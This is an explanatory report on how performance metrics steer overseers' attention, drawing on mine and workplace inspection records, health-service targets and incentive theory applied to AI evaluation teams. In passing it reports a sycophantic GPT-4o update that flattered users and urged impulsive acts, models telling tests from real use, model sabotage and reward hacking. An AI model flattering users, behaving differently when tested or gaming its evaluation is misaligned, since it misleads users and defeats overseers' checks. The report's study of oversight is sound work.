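# How overseers' own performance metrics shape which AI risks get caught

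## Who checks AI systems, and how the checkers are judged

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models, and some governments, employ people to check those models for dangers, such as helping someone make a weapon, deceiving users or having safeguards that fail under attack. This report calls these people overseers, along with anyone else whose job is to find risks in other people's work, such as mine inspectors and hospital safety staff. The managers, funders and clients they answer to often judge them by a number, such as models tested, reports delivered on time, attacks that succeeded or incidents that did not occur. A number that decides an overseer's funding, pay or praise is a performance metric. It also influences which risks the overseer looks for, because time spent on measured work cannot be spent on anything else. There is little direct evidence of this influence on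 AI overseers, and most of what researchers know about it comes from older institutions.

### Six inspections at Upper Big Branch

The US Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) must by law inspect every underground mine in full at least four times a year, but it never did so in its first thirty years. The chairman of a House committee pushed the agency to finish on time, and in October 2007 it launched a "100 Percent Plan" (Occupational Health & Safety, *MSHA Meets Inspection Goal*, 2008). A month later, its parent department's inspector general reported that MSHA had missed required inspections at 107 of the country's 731 underground coal mines in fiscal 2006 (Department of Labor OIG, 2007). MSHA added more than 360 inspectors, paid $10 million in overtime and completed every mandatory inspection in fiscal 2008 (Insurance Journal, 2008). Deaths also fell, to 34 in 2009, according to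 the Department of Labor's *Mining fatalities fall to all-time low in 2009*.

On 5 April 2010, a methane ignition at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia grew into a coal dust explosion that killed 29 miners, the deadliest US coal mine disaster in nearly forty years. Judged by the number of inspections, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) had done its duty there. It had carried out one regular inspection in each of the six preceding quarters and had cited 684 violations. MSHA (2012), the agency's review of its own conduct, found that inspectors did not cite accumulations of coal dust in passages beside the coal face. Operators spread rock dust, an inert powder, to stop coal dust from exploding. In older parts of the mine, inspectors followed agency procedures and judged by eye whether there was enough of it, although studies had found visual checks unreliable. On four visits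 to one passage, inspectors did not cite the operator for leaving out roof supports that its approved plan required.

A second group, the four-expert Independent Assessment Panel, examined the same events in *An Independent Panel Assessment of An Internal Review of MSHA Enforcement Actions* (2012). The panel traced a chain from the missing supports to a roof fall, then to weak airflow and a build-up of methane. It accepted that the mine's operator caused the explosion, but concluded that timely enforcement would have made the disaster less likely and might have prevented it.

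Finishing the mandatory inspections had taken people away from other work. Managers assigned technical specialists and special investigators to help, and many inspectors missed their two-week retraining. According to the full text of the internal review (MSHA, 2012), trainees inspected parts of Upper Big Branch unaccompanied on about 2 percent of inspection days, which some staff attributed to the need to finish on time. Even so, inspectors did not reach some areas of the mine in each of the six rounds. Six weeks after the explosion, Senator Tom Harkin, who chaired the subcommittee that funds the agency, opened a hearing on the disaster. He said the subcommittee's money had made it possible to complete "100 percent" of required inspections, and that this had led to record low death rates (transcript in Senate Appropriations Committee, *Investing in Mine Safety*, 2011).

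### The overseers of AI

Five kinds of overseer check AI systems, and each answers to a different party. In the table below, "developer" means a company that builds and releases AI models.

| Overseer | What it does | Who judges it | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation team at a developer | Runs set tests for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour | Managers who also have a release date to meet | Staff, computing budget, a say in release decisions |
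| Red team, in-house or hired | Tries deliberately to make a system fail, in order to find its weaknesses | Whoever commissioned the attack | The next contract, bonuses, standing among peers |
| Government institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute | Tests models and does research for the state | Ministers and legislators | Budget, and access to models where developers grant it by choice |
| Outside auditor | Checks a developer's safety claims or procedures | The client, and sometimes a regulator | Renewal of the contract, reputation |
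| Safety board | Reads summaries of the evidence and advises on or decides a release | Directors, shareholders, the public | Influence, information, seats |

What each AI overseer can lose depends on who pays it and who gives it access. Few studies have measured how much the prospect of such a loss changes an overseer's work.

Outside AI overseers have less secure access than mine inspectors, who have a legal right to enter. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements. Without such a law, an institute or auditor may need the goodwill of a company it has just criticised to test that company's next model.

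A single developer uses several of these overseers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's sequence of checks. Staff run a candidate model through fixed sets of test questions. Experienced testers talk to it at length and form an impression, a step the company informally calls a "vibe check". Safety evaluations follow, and these can block a launch. At the time, they mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do. The most advanced models also go to internal and external red teams. The final step is an A/B test, in which a small number of users receive the new version and the company compares their ratings and habits with those of other users.

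### Misses and false alarms

An overseer can miss a real risk, or raise a false alarm by reporting a risk that turns out not to be real or not to matter. A false alarm wastes somebody's money or time, and that person objects. Harkin told his hearing that mine operators had contested about 7 percent of citations in 2006 and more than 25 percent in 2009. A contested citation is not necessarily wrong, but each dispute called the inspector's judgement into question. Nobody disputes a missed risk when it is missed, because it leaves no record until it causes harm, and a rare danger may cause none for years.

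Successes are hard to see for the same reason. "You never know the accidents that you prevent," the head of MSHA told the Associated Press, whose report Insurance Journal carried.

To count what a checker missed, someone else has to check the same cases independently. The inspector general of the US health department did this for hospitals. Its reviewers identified 299 harm events among 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018, then asked the hospitals what their own systems had recorded. According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), 154 hospitals returned surveys on 266 of the events in 2023, and 49 percent of those events were absent from the hospitals' reporting and surveillance systems. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* adds that hospitals did not investigate all the events they did capture. TechTarget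 notes that the equivalent share in 2012 was 86 percent, so hospitals had improved a good deal. The 49 percent figure came out more than six years after the patients were discharged.

A second search is even harder with AI. The hospital reviewers looked for harm that had already happened to known patients, whereas a test before release looks for what a model might do later, when other people use it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. Two teams running similar tests on such a model could reach the same wrong conclusion.

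### Goodhart's law, and the part that stands for the whole

Because misses are so hard to count, managers and funders count something else. Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart framed for statistics in general, holds that a regularity tends to collapse once somebody puts pressure on it to control an outcome. FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* gives Marilyn Strathern's better-known wording from 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

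Goodhart's law is easy to overstate. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe how pursuing a metric can improve a system up to a point, after which pushing further doesn't help or does harm. They attribute this to several separate mechanisms. MSHA's target is consistent with this pattern. A hurried inspection is better for a mine than none, and the plan did get inspectors into mines they had been skipping.

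In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) studied the targets that the British government set for English health services in the early 2000s, when managers risked dismissal over poor figures. Some of what a health service does has good measures, which they call "dials". A larger part has only "tin openers", imperfect indicators that can prompt an inquiry but cannot settle one. For the rest, no usable data exist, or the government has given the work a lower priority. Governing by targets assumes that the measured part can stand for the whole. Bevan and Hood call this synecdoche, after the figure of speech, and stress that the assumption is hard to meet even where nobody cheats.

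Bevan and Hood cite a case from a parliamentary inquiry in which a large hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. Incident forms recorded 25 patients who lost their sight over two years as a result. Bevan and Hood argue that when a figure comes in on target, as this one did, those at the top cannot tell whether all is well, whether staff neglected unmeasured work to meet the target, whether they met it in a way that defeats its purpose, or whether someone altered the data.

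Hospitals deliver care and do not oversee anyone, so the size of these effects need not carry over to overseers. The reasoning does. At Upper Big Branch the number of completed inspections was a dial. The explosiveness of the dust in the older workings was something on which the agency had no usable data, because nobody had taken the samples. (The next section puts this gap between what a metric rewards and what would reduce harm into numbers.)

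According to OpenAI, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive acts. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update had done well on test sets, and users in the A/B test liked it, but no test in the release process tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the favourable test results. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary, objects that OpenAI tests for particular things and "not for worrisome things in general".

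The metrics in this episode evaluated the model, not the people who tested it. The episode is good evidence that people can treat a set of measures as a full assessment and fail to catch a danger. OpenAI does not say in its account whether the testers' own targets steered them away from sycophancy.

### Other reasons why overseers miss things

A miss is no proof that a metric caused it, and Upper Big Branch offers material for four other explanations.

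Budget cuts before 2006 had shrunk the inspectorate, and the district had not yet recovered the experience it lost. The lead inspectors at the mine had been with the agency for an average of 30 months, including training, and a recruit needs about two years to qualify. The operator also obstructed inspections. It warned its foremen when inspectors arrived, recorded hazards in private production reports instead of the official books, and intimidated miners who might have spoken up. The independent panel gave this obstruction limited weight as an explanation, because no operator could have hidden coal dust throughout a mine or the absence of roof supports.

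The fourth rival explanation is capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the party it oversees. A former supervisor of the district's ventilation department was working for the mine's owner at the time of the explosion. Copies of 2004 memoranda about methane at the mine turned up afterwards in a box the supervisor had left behind, and the staff who approved the new ventilation plan had not known of them. However, the internal review team concluded that potential conflicts of interest had no bearing on the agency's work at the mine. A captured agency would also have been unlikely to cite the mine as heavily as this one did. In fiscal 2009, the district's inspectors wrote more citations and orders there for "unwarrantable failure", a grave category, than any other US mine received.

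These explanations predict different patterns. If a company has captured its overseers, they should be lenient towards it on every kind of risk. If overseers lack money, they should do less work of every kind. If they lack access, the gaps should be in the areas where the company controls access, and if they lack skill, they should fail to solve hard problems even when they have plenty of time. If a metric is the cause, overseers should put more effort into what it counts and less into what it omits, and the pattern should change when the metric does. Bengio and colleagues' finding about models that recognise tests belongs with skill and technique, because such models would cause misses even in a team that wasn't judged by any metric.

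Several causes worked together at the mine. Lack of money and experience explains why MSHA could not do everything, but not why it put routine visits ahead of specialist work and retraining. The 100 percent target is the more likely cause of that choice, although the law would have required the quarterly inspections even without a plan or a senator counting them.

### Three grades of evidence

The most convincing evidence that a metric influences behaviour comes from measuring behaviour exactly at the metric's threshold or deadline. English ambulance services had to reach 75 percent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Bevan and Hood reproduce two distributions of response times, one that declines smoothly past eight minutes and one with a spike at eight minutes. The spike strongly implies that somebody had reclassified slower journeys. Health inspectors found such "corrected"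 times in a third of ambulance services. Budgets, skills and loyalties would not easily explain the spike, because they do not change between the eighth minute and the ninth.

Comparing different bodies gives weaker evidence. In March 2003, records showed that almost no patients in England had waited more than twelve months for planned hospital admission, compared with 10 percent of those on the waiting list in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland. Those three countries did not use England's system of published ratings and sanctions. Bevan and Hood treat this as a natural experiment, but the four health services may also have differed in other ways, and some of the English figures came from managers whose jobs depended on them.

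Testimony, the third grade, includes surveys, inquiries, expert opinion and what organisations report about themselves. Its claims are often the most direct and the least proven. In 2008 a mineworkers' union spokesman claimed that inspectors had in the past rushed to finish their reviews, but the union had its own dispute with the agency. The independent panel on Upper Big Branch wrote that inspectors, especially inexperienced ones, "may focus disproportionately on violations that are readily visible" and miss more serious ones that take time to find. The panel had read 28 interview transcripts and was sure enough of the danger to recommend analysing the metrics MSHA used to judge its staff, but it had not done that analysis itself. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is also testimony. The company was describing its own mistake, and it deserves some credit for admitting that staff had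 raised doubts before the launch.

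## How a metric moves attention: a model with numbers

Economists have a standard explanation for why people neglect the parts of a job that nobody measures. They developed it for teachers, builders and company managers, and the evidence for it comes from occupations like these. Its predictions about AI overseers still need testing.

### Why a fixed wage can be best

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect what the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking, and skill in speaking and writing. Both sides could be right, because a bonus makes people work harder and also directs their attention toward what it rewards. Earlier models left out the second effect because they gave the worker only one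 task.

In the 1991 model, an employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to some measured result. The worker has a single pool of attention to divide among several tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assumed that people enjoy working up to a point. Workers will do that much for a fixed wage, on whatever the employer asks, and need extra pay only for work beyond it.

Their central proof concerns a homeowner and a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not his courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and without those the job is worth nothing. Without a bonus, the builder works as many hours as he is content to and divides them as the homeowner wishes. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes an hour spent on punctuality worth more to him than an hour spent on the other qualities. He therefore neglects them, and the job becomes worthless.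 The best contract pays a fixed wage, even if the builder does not mind risk.

That all-or-nothing answer depends on the strong assumptions that the builder finds every task equally tiring and that the unmeasured one is indispensable. The milder, more general result is that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the reward should be for any other task that competes for the same time. If the two tasks help each other, the reward should instead be stronger, because it brings more of the unmeasured task too. AI overseers probably face both situations. A team can reuse software built for routine tests on unusual ones, but time spent writing up routine results leaves less time for odd ones.

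Holmstrom and Milgrom found some support for the theory in how firms pay people. Among makers of electronic components, the difficulty of measuring one person's sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used independent agents. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90 percent of each extra dollar of sales, while managers of company-owned outlets of the same chains typically got no explicit bonus. Firms may have had other reasons for these choices.

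### Harm, credit and the angle between them

In papers from 1992 and 2002, the economist George Baker studied a related problem, in which an employer has a single measure that weights the worker's efforts in the wrong proportions. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) sets out the algebra, building on Baker's work and a 1994 paper by Feltham and Xie. The algebra carries over easily to an overseer.

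Suppose the overseer puts effort *a* into each of several risks. Each unit of effort on a given risk reduces harm by *f*, so the total harm reduced across all the risks is V = Σ f·a. The same unit raises the overseer's performance metric by *g*, so the metric is P = Σ g·a. The burden of this effort on the overseer is Σ a²/2, so each further unit on the same risk is more burdensome than the last. The overseer receives a reward of b for each point of P. For now, the model leaves out luck and the overseer's dislike of an uncertain income.

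Someone who cared about the whole result would work on each risk until the next unit of effort cost as much as the harm it prevented. The next unit costs *a* and prevents *f* of harm, so the ideal is *a* = *f*. Total harm reduced minus the cost of effort is then ½Σ*f*².

For the overseer, the burden of the next unit of effort is still *a*, but the reward is b·g, so the overseer chooses a = b·g. The harm figures *f* no longer affect the choice. A bigger reward makes the overseer work harder but doesn't change the mix of work.

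With that behaviour, the net benefit is b·Σfg − ½b²·Σg². The manager can choose b, and the best choice is b = Σfg / Σg², which gives a net benefit of ½(Σfg)² / Σg². Dividing this by the ideal ½Σf² gives the share of the ideal benefit that the metric can achieve at best:

(Σfg)² / (Σf² · Σg²) = cos²θ

Here θ is the angle between *f* and *g*, drawn as two arrows in a space with one axis for each risk. The share is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In that case, no reward can make the metric useful. The arrows' lengths don't affect the share, because the manager can correct for them by changing b. The angle is therefore a precise measure of distortion, the gap between what a metric rewards and what would reduce harm most.

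In *Formal Measures in Informal Management*, Gibbons and Kaplan write the best reward as the length of *f* divided by the length of *g*, times cos θ. So the best reward weakens as alignment worsens, which Baker found in 1992.

### Four risks and two metrics

An imaginary team checks an AI model for four risks: common harmful answers, biased answers, help with weapons, and sabotage, in which the model deliberately undermines the people using it. Managers could judge the team by how many failures it confirms. Common harmful answers are easy to find and would raise that count quickly, while sabotage would add nothing because nobody has caught any yet. Managers could instead use a broader score that also gives credit for serious work on the rarer risks.

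| Risk | Harm reduced per unit of effort (f) | Ideal share of attention | Credit under the count (g) | Share of attention under the count | Credit under the broader score (g) | Share of attention under the broader score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common harmful answers | 1 | 8% | 5 | 56% | 2 | 25% |
| Biased answers | 1 | 8% | 3 | 33% | 1 | 12.5% |
| Weapons help | 4 | 33% | 1 | 11% | 3 | 37.5% |
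| Sabotage by the model | 6 | 50% | 0 | 0% | 2 | 25% |

For the count, Σfg is 12, Σf² is 54 and Σg² is 35. The share is 144/1,890, or about 0.08, and the angle is 74 degrees. Even with the best possible reward, the team delivers about 8 percent of the benefit it could have. For the broader score, Σfg is 27 and Σg² is 18, so the share is 729/972, or 0.75, and the angle is 30 degrees.

The broader score gives common harmful answers three times the attention they deserve, and sabotage only half as much as it deserves. It still achieves three quarters of the ideal benefit, which suggests that a metric with roughly the right priorities provides most of the benefit of an exact one.

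The best value of b, the reward on the count, is only 0.34, and any value above about 0.69 has a negative net result. If the managers set b at 1, the team reduces harm by 12 units at a cost of 17.5, so everyone would have been better off if it had done nothing.

Nobody knows the true values of *f*, least of all for sabotage. If work on sabotage prevented only as much harm as work on bias, the two shares would be 0.22 and 0.85. The gap would be narrower, but the broader score would still do better. The count would do better only if common failures caused most of the preventable harm, which may be true for some products.

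Budde warns that the cosine formula holds only when the tasks are separate and equally hard. If work on sabotage is four times as hard, the ideal includes less of it, and the shares become 0.15 and 0.80. When work on one task makes another easier, the formula can give too low a figure. In Budde's two-task example, it gives one half, but the correct figure is three quarters. Luck in the results lowers the benefit further when the overseer dislikes risk.

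A broad score is also harder to maintain as AI models use more tools. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, applied the 1991 theory to AI models, treating the model as the worker and its evaluation as the metric. They count the things that can go wrong when a model uses several tools, including interactions between pairs of tools. If every pair matters, 10 tools give at least 55 things to check, and 20 tools give at least 210. Unless the evaluation budget grows as fast as the number of pairs, the evaluation covers a shrinking share of them. Managers who want a broad score for the overseers of such models would face the same problem.

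### When the hours are fixed

In Baker's version, the team can always work longer, so credit for finding common harmful answers takes no time away from looking for sabotage. The team spends no time on sabotage only because finding it earns no credit. Most real teams have a fixed number of hours, so the two tasks compete for attention, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

Suppose the team cares about harm for its own sake, at a quarter of its full weight, and has three units of effort to spend. With no reward on the count, it divides its effort in the ideal proportions, with half on sabotage, and reduces harm by 13.5 units. With a reward of 0.34, the best value in the earlier version, it reduces harm by about 8.4 units. With a reward of 1, it spends 2.5 units of effort on common harmful answers, 0.5 on biased ones and none on weapons or sabotage, and reduces harm by 3 units. Only the reward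 differs between these cases, and the best reward for this team is zero, as it was for the builder.

### Moving targets and pass marks

Managers seldom pay a steady rate per point. Often they set a target, and the way they set it has effects of its own.

Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, describe the ratchet effect as arising when better performance today leads to a tougher standard tomorrow. Suppose a team earns b for each point above its target, and this year's result becomes next year's target. An extra point earns b this year but reduces next year's earnings by b, so the team has no reason to score it. If only half of any improvement goes into the new target, the team keeps half of the reward. A team that could document 60 failures may stop at 50 and save the other ten for next year.

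Holding back known failures is plainly bad, but a ratchet also weakens a bad metric's influence on overseers. In the fixed-hours example, they then shift attention back to weapons and sabotage. Whether the ratchet does net harm therefore depends on how good the metric was to begin with.

A pass mark produces a threshold effect, in which the team stops working once it reaches the mark. Suppose the team judged by the count receives a prize worth 5 units of effort for scoring 12 points. Reaching 12 takes a minimum of about 2.1 units, and the team stops there because a thirteenth point earns nothing. If the managers raise the mark to 20, the minimum rises to about 5.7 units, which is more than the prize is worth, so a team with no other motive gives up. A demanding mark can therefore produce less work than an easy one. Neither mark changes where the effort goes, because the easiest way to reach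 any score on the count is to focus on common harmful answers.

### Errors that somebody complains about

False alarms draw objections at once, while most misses stay hidden. Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective* explains this imbalance for public officials, whose superiors judge them largely by complaints. A guilty suspect does not complain that the police failed to arrest him, and an immigrant who received a residence permit by mistake does not hand it back. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) showed that this kind of oversight gives officials a reason to give in to people they should refuse. A developer likewise has little reason to report that a dangerous model got through.

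In this invented example, a test leaves a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model does 100 units of harm, and delaying a safe one does 5. Staying silent does 10 units of harm on average and raising the alarm does 4.5, so the overseer should raise the alarm. But suppose the overseer takes the full blame for every false alarm and for only one miss in five, because the other misses come to light too late or never. The overseer then expects 2 units of blame for staying silent and still expects 4.5 for raising the alarm. An overseer who cares only about blame will stay silent unless people trace at least 45 percent of misses back to their source.

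The imbalance can also reverse. After a notorious disaster, overseers may expect so much blame for a second miss that they raise alarms about everything. The model predicts only that they will lean towards whichever error is penalised less.

Some evidence of this comes from older regulators. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, argued that officials who care about the public may still decide badly to keep interest groups quiet and their own mistakes out of sight. In the published version, Leaver tested the idea on the state commissions that regulate electricity prices in the United States. Commissions whose members served longer terms reviewed prices more often, and households there paid lower bills. The data fitted the explanation that officials fear criticism and went against the rival explanation, capture by the industry. They show only an association, and states with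 longer terms may differ in other ways, but the result counts against blaming capture for every timid overseer.

### Overseers who care anyway

In the simplest version of the model, overseers care only about the reward. Most people who choose such work care about other things too. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) reviews studies of motives other than pay. Researchers in companies accept lower pay for the chance to do more fundamental science, and doctors resist weighing the cost of a treatment because doing so conflicts with their reasons for practising medicine. A 2019 experiment by Cassar supported the prediction that a sense of mission can replace financial rewards.

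Adding such a motive to the four-risk example changes the result a great deal. If the team judged by the count values harm reduction at a quarter of its full weight and can work as long as it likes, it achieves 44 percent of the ideal benefit with no reward at all. The best reward on the count raises that to only 48 percent, so nearly all of the benefit comes from the team's own concern. When hours were fixed, however, a strong reward outweighed the same concern. Professional pride protects neglected risks best when people have time to spare, but many testing teams have a release date that limits their time.

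Wang and Huang reach a similar conclusion for AI models. In their setup, a worker with limited resources gives some weight to the evaluation and the rest to the true goal. Concern for the true goal reduces the distortion, but they prove that the worker still falls short of the ideal as long as the evaluation carries any weight. In the basic case, where every kind of quality takes the same effort to produce, the worker puts too little effort into each unmeasured kind.

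Concern for reputation can improve or worsen how people direct their effort. In Kaarbøe and Olsen's model, a worker whose future employers can observe real contributions puts extra effort into what matters, in proportion to *f*. If employers judge by the measured result, the extra effort goes into what the metric counts, in proportion to *g*. Kaarbøe and Olsen note that teachers may teach to the test even without a bonus, because good scores make them look talented and can lead to a later raise. Abolishing a bonus therefore doesn't remove overseers' incentive to improve a number that their peers and future employers still see. Close colleagues who study one another's reports may be a better influence than a public ranking, though nobody seems to have measured this among AI evaluators.

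An organisation can also choose whom it hires. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) models a chief executive who divides a company's resources between profits, which the board can measure well, and social impact, which it cannot. The board may do best to appoint someone who cares about impact more than it does, and then reward profits strongly, because the executive's bias offsets the incentive to favour profits. By the same logic, a safety team that has to meet a target count should hire people with a stubborn interest in sabotage. However, too strong a bias destroys value, and the bias is worth less when the board can measure impact better. The paper is also purely theoretical and is about chief executives rather than safety teams.

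### Keeping the weights uncertain

If overseers respond to known weights, managers could keep the weights uncertain. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who wanted to keep civil service candidates from knowing which part of the syllabus the examiners would test. They also report that some American law schools, knowing the weights used in a published ranking, cut their full-time intake to raise the median test scores that counted towards it and created make-work jobs to improve their graduates' employment figures.

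In their model, a worker has two tasks, and only the worker knows which is easier. The employer wants a balance of both. With open and simple pay formulas, the employer cannot get every kind of worker to do some of each, even by offering a choice of contracts. Alternatively, the employer can announce two formulas, each favouring a different task, and choose between them at random. The worker must act before learning which formula applies.

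An overseer with ten hours could close 12 cases on one risk or 10 on another, but will learn only afterwards which risk counts toward the metric. If the two are equally likely to count, an overseer who spends all ten hours on the easier risk gets credit for either 12 cases or none, an average of 6. Splitting the time evenly gives either 6 or 5, an average of 5.5. An overseer who dislikes gambling will accept the slightly lower average and cover both risks.

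Ederer and colleagues prove that uncertainty helps the employer only under three conditions. The worker must know something about the tasks that the employer does not, the worker must dislike risk enough to spread the effort, and the employer must value balance enough. If any of these is missing, some open scheme does better, because workers want higher pay for bearing the uncertainty. Even when all three hold, uncertainty is not always best. The case for it is strongest when the worker only slightly prefers one task, when the worker strongly dislikes risk and the measures are precise, or when errors in the two measures tend to move together. The comparison covers only simple pay formulas. In principle a complicated open formula could do as well, though few people would understand it.

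AI overseers plausibly meet the first condition, since a testing team usually knows better than its managers which risks are easy to score on. How far they meet the other two is unknown. Balance is not quite the right aim when one risk deserves half of the attention. The scheme also needs a usable measure of every task. If the managers in the four-risk example chose at random each year how to weight harmful answers, biased answers and weapons help, the team would spread its work over those three and still do none on sabotage.

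## Judged by volume: counts of inspections, cases and models tested

An activity count adds up work done, such as inspections completed, cases filed or models tested. Each item usually counts the same however long it took, so overseers who want a high count have a reason to neglect the risks that take longest to examine. The US regulators of workplaces and financial markets have published enough figures to test this prediction. Government institutes that test AI models also publish counts, but nobody appears to have measured whether those counts change what the institutes test.

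### Three ways to score an inspection

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is the federal agency that inspects American workplaces. The law sets it no inspection quota, but for a long time it measured its enforcement mainly by the number of inspections it completed. Inspecting a trench counted the same as inspecting an oil refinery. Kapust (2019), OSHA's acting head of enforcement programmes, conceded in a memorandum to regional managers, *Revisions to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) Weighting System*, that the count had created "an unintended incentive to complete less demanding inspections". The memorandum gives no figures for how many demanding inspections OSHA did not carry out as a result.

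OSHA first corrected how it counted inspections in October 2015, at the start of fiscal 2016. After a two-year pilot, every inspection would earn "enforcement units", according to an announcement carried by the trade magazine ISHN. Routine inspections would earn one unit and the most demanding inspections eight. A process-safety inspection, which checks whether a refinery or chemical plant can prevent explosions and toxic leaks, would earn seven.

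A later white paper from OSHA gives the formula behind the units:

units = ½ × (average days for this kind of inspection ÷ average days for all inspections + average hours for this kind ÷ average hours for all)

When the system began, the average inspection stayed open for 36 days and took 27.8 hours of work. A type of inspection that averaged 72 days and 83.4 hours, twice as many days and three times as many hours, would therefore count as 2.5 units, the average of 2 and 3.

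If every hour of work earns the same credit, an inspector with fixed hours gains nothing by choosing one kind of work over another, and can choose according to how dangerous each hazard seems. OSHA's 2015 system only partly achieved this. Days are a poor measure of effort, since a file that waits a month for a laboratory result gains credit while nobody works on it. OSHA also gave extra units to only about 12 to 14 percent of inspections, and all the others earned one unit each, including those that took half the average effort.

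The second correction applied from fiscal 2020. Kapust explained that an inspection's value depended on the types of hazard and the choice of workplaces as well as on time. OSHA kept the formula as a base and multiplied the result by a factor that reflected its priorities. Planned inspections for falls, trench collapses, electrical hazards and moving objects had a base of 0.5, but a factor of 6 raised them to three units. Process-safety inspections were grouped with inspections after deaths and catastrophes, which had a base of 2.5 and a factor of 2, making five units.

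Dividing the credit by the base shows what each unit of effort earned under the three systems.

| Kind of inspection | Effort (average inspection = 1) | Credit per unit of effort, plain count | Credit per unit of effort, 2015 weights | Credit per unit of effort, fiscal 2020 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls, trenches, electrical hazards and similar | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Process safety | 2.5 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
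| Cases OSHA classes as significant | 5.5 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Everything without a special weight | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Under the plain count, a unit of effort on falls earned five times as much credit as one on process safety. The 2015 weights gave somewhat more credit to process safety. The revision favored falls again, by three to one, even though Kapust named process safety as an example of the complex work the revision was meant to encourage.

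The effort figure for process safety is doubtful because it is an average for a group in which inspections after deaths outnumber process-safety inspections by about four to one. If the seven units assigned in 2015 reflect the real effort, fall inspections earned 14 times as much credit as process-safety inspections for the same effort under the plain count, twice as much under the 2015 weights and more than 8 times as much under the revision. With either effort figure, the revision made refinery inspections less attractive relative to fall inspections than the 2015 weights had.

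The revision could still be justified. Falls, electrocutions, moving objects and crushing are the leading causes of death on construction sites, excluding road collisions, and an hour of inspection spent on these hazards may well prevent more deaths than an hour at a refinery. For the fiscal 2020 weights to be right, it would have to prevent about three times as much harm as the refinery hour. OSHA's white paper does not estimate this and describes the factors as matching the agency's priorities "qualitatively".

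In fiscal 2025, OSHA replaced this system with an Enforcement Impact Index. OSHA's enforcement summary lists three criteria for extra credit: heavy use of enforcement resources, hazards the agency has chosen to emphasise, and its current priority goals. The summary does not state how much credit each kind of inspection earns, so the calculation in the table cannot be extended to the new system.

### More points for the same inspections

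Each change of weights also changed the total that counted as a good year. When OSHA applied the fiscal 2020 weights to the 32,023 inspections it had completed in fiscal 2018, the total rose 58 percent, from 38,760 units to 61,197. Most of the increase came from about 10,200 planned inspections for falls and similar hazards, most of which went from one unit to three. Process safety's share of all units fell from about 4 percent to about 2 percent.

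OSHA warned in its white paper that old and new units were not comparable, and it ran the two systems side by side. A legislator who saw only the yearly totals could still have mistaken the new scale for an increase in activity. The average inspection in fiscal 2018 was worth 1.21 units under the first weights and 1.91 under the second. The average inspection in fiscal 2024 was worth about 2.6 points under the Enforcement Impact Index.

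OSHA rescored three earlier years to show how the index would have worked, but its totals for unplanned inspections are inconsistent. The totals for fiscal 2022 and 2023 include about 3,200 and 3,300 points for investigations that did not involve a visit. The fiscal 2024 total leaves out the corresponding 3,295 points, probably because of a clerical error. As published, the total falls from 52,621 in fiscal 2023 to 50,061 in fiscal 2024. With the missing points, it rises to 53,356.

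### Whether inspectors chose differently

When the 2015 weights took effect, the National Law Review's *Complex OSHA Inspections to Get More Attention Under New Enforcement Weighting* predicted more process-safety inspections at refineries and chemical plants. Each such inspection earned seven units under those weights, which lasted through fiscal 2019. OSHA counted 238 of these inspections in fiscal 2016, 137 in 2017 and 231 in 2018, according to its white paper, and 172 in 2019, according to its summary for that year. The number did not trend upward over the four years.

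This is weak evidence that the weights failed. A fair test would compare these figures with the years before October 2015, but published figures for process-safety inspections seem to start only afterwards. OSHA's summary for fiscal 2016 gives total inspections back to 2011 but process-safety inspections for 2016 alone, with a slightly different figure of 234. Under the plain count, OSHA might have done 100 process-safety inspections a year, in which case the weights worked well, or it might have done 300. The number also dropped to 137 and recovered a year later while the weights stayed the same, so something else was changing it by about a hundred inspections at a time. With swings that large, even one or two years of earlier figures would be little help in judging the weights.

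The total number of inspections fits the theory somewhat better. If weights encourage longer inspections, staff should complete fewer, and the total fell 11 percent in the first year, from 35,820 to 31,948. But it had been falling since fiscal 2012, and from January 2015 employers had to report severe injuries, which added unplanned work. Planned inspections fell by almost a quarter in that first year, while unplanned ones held steady.

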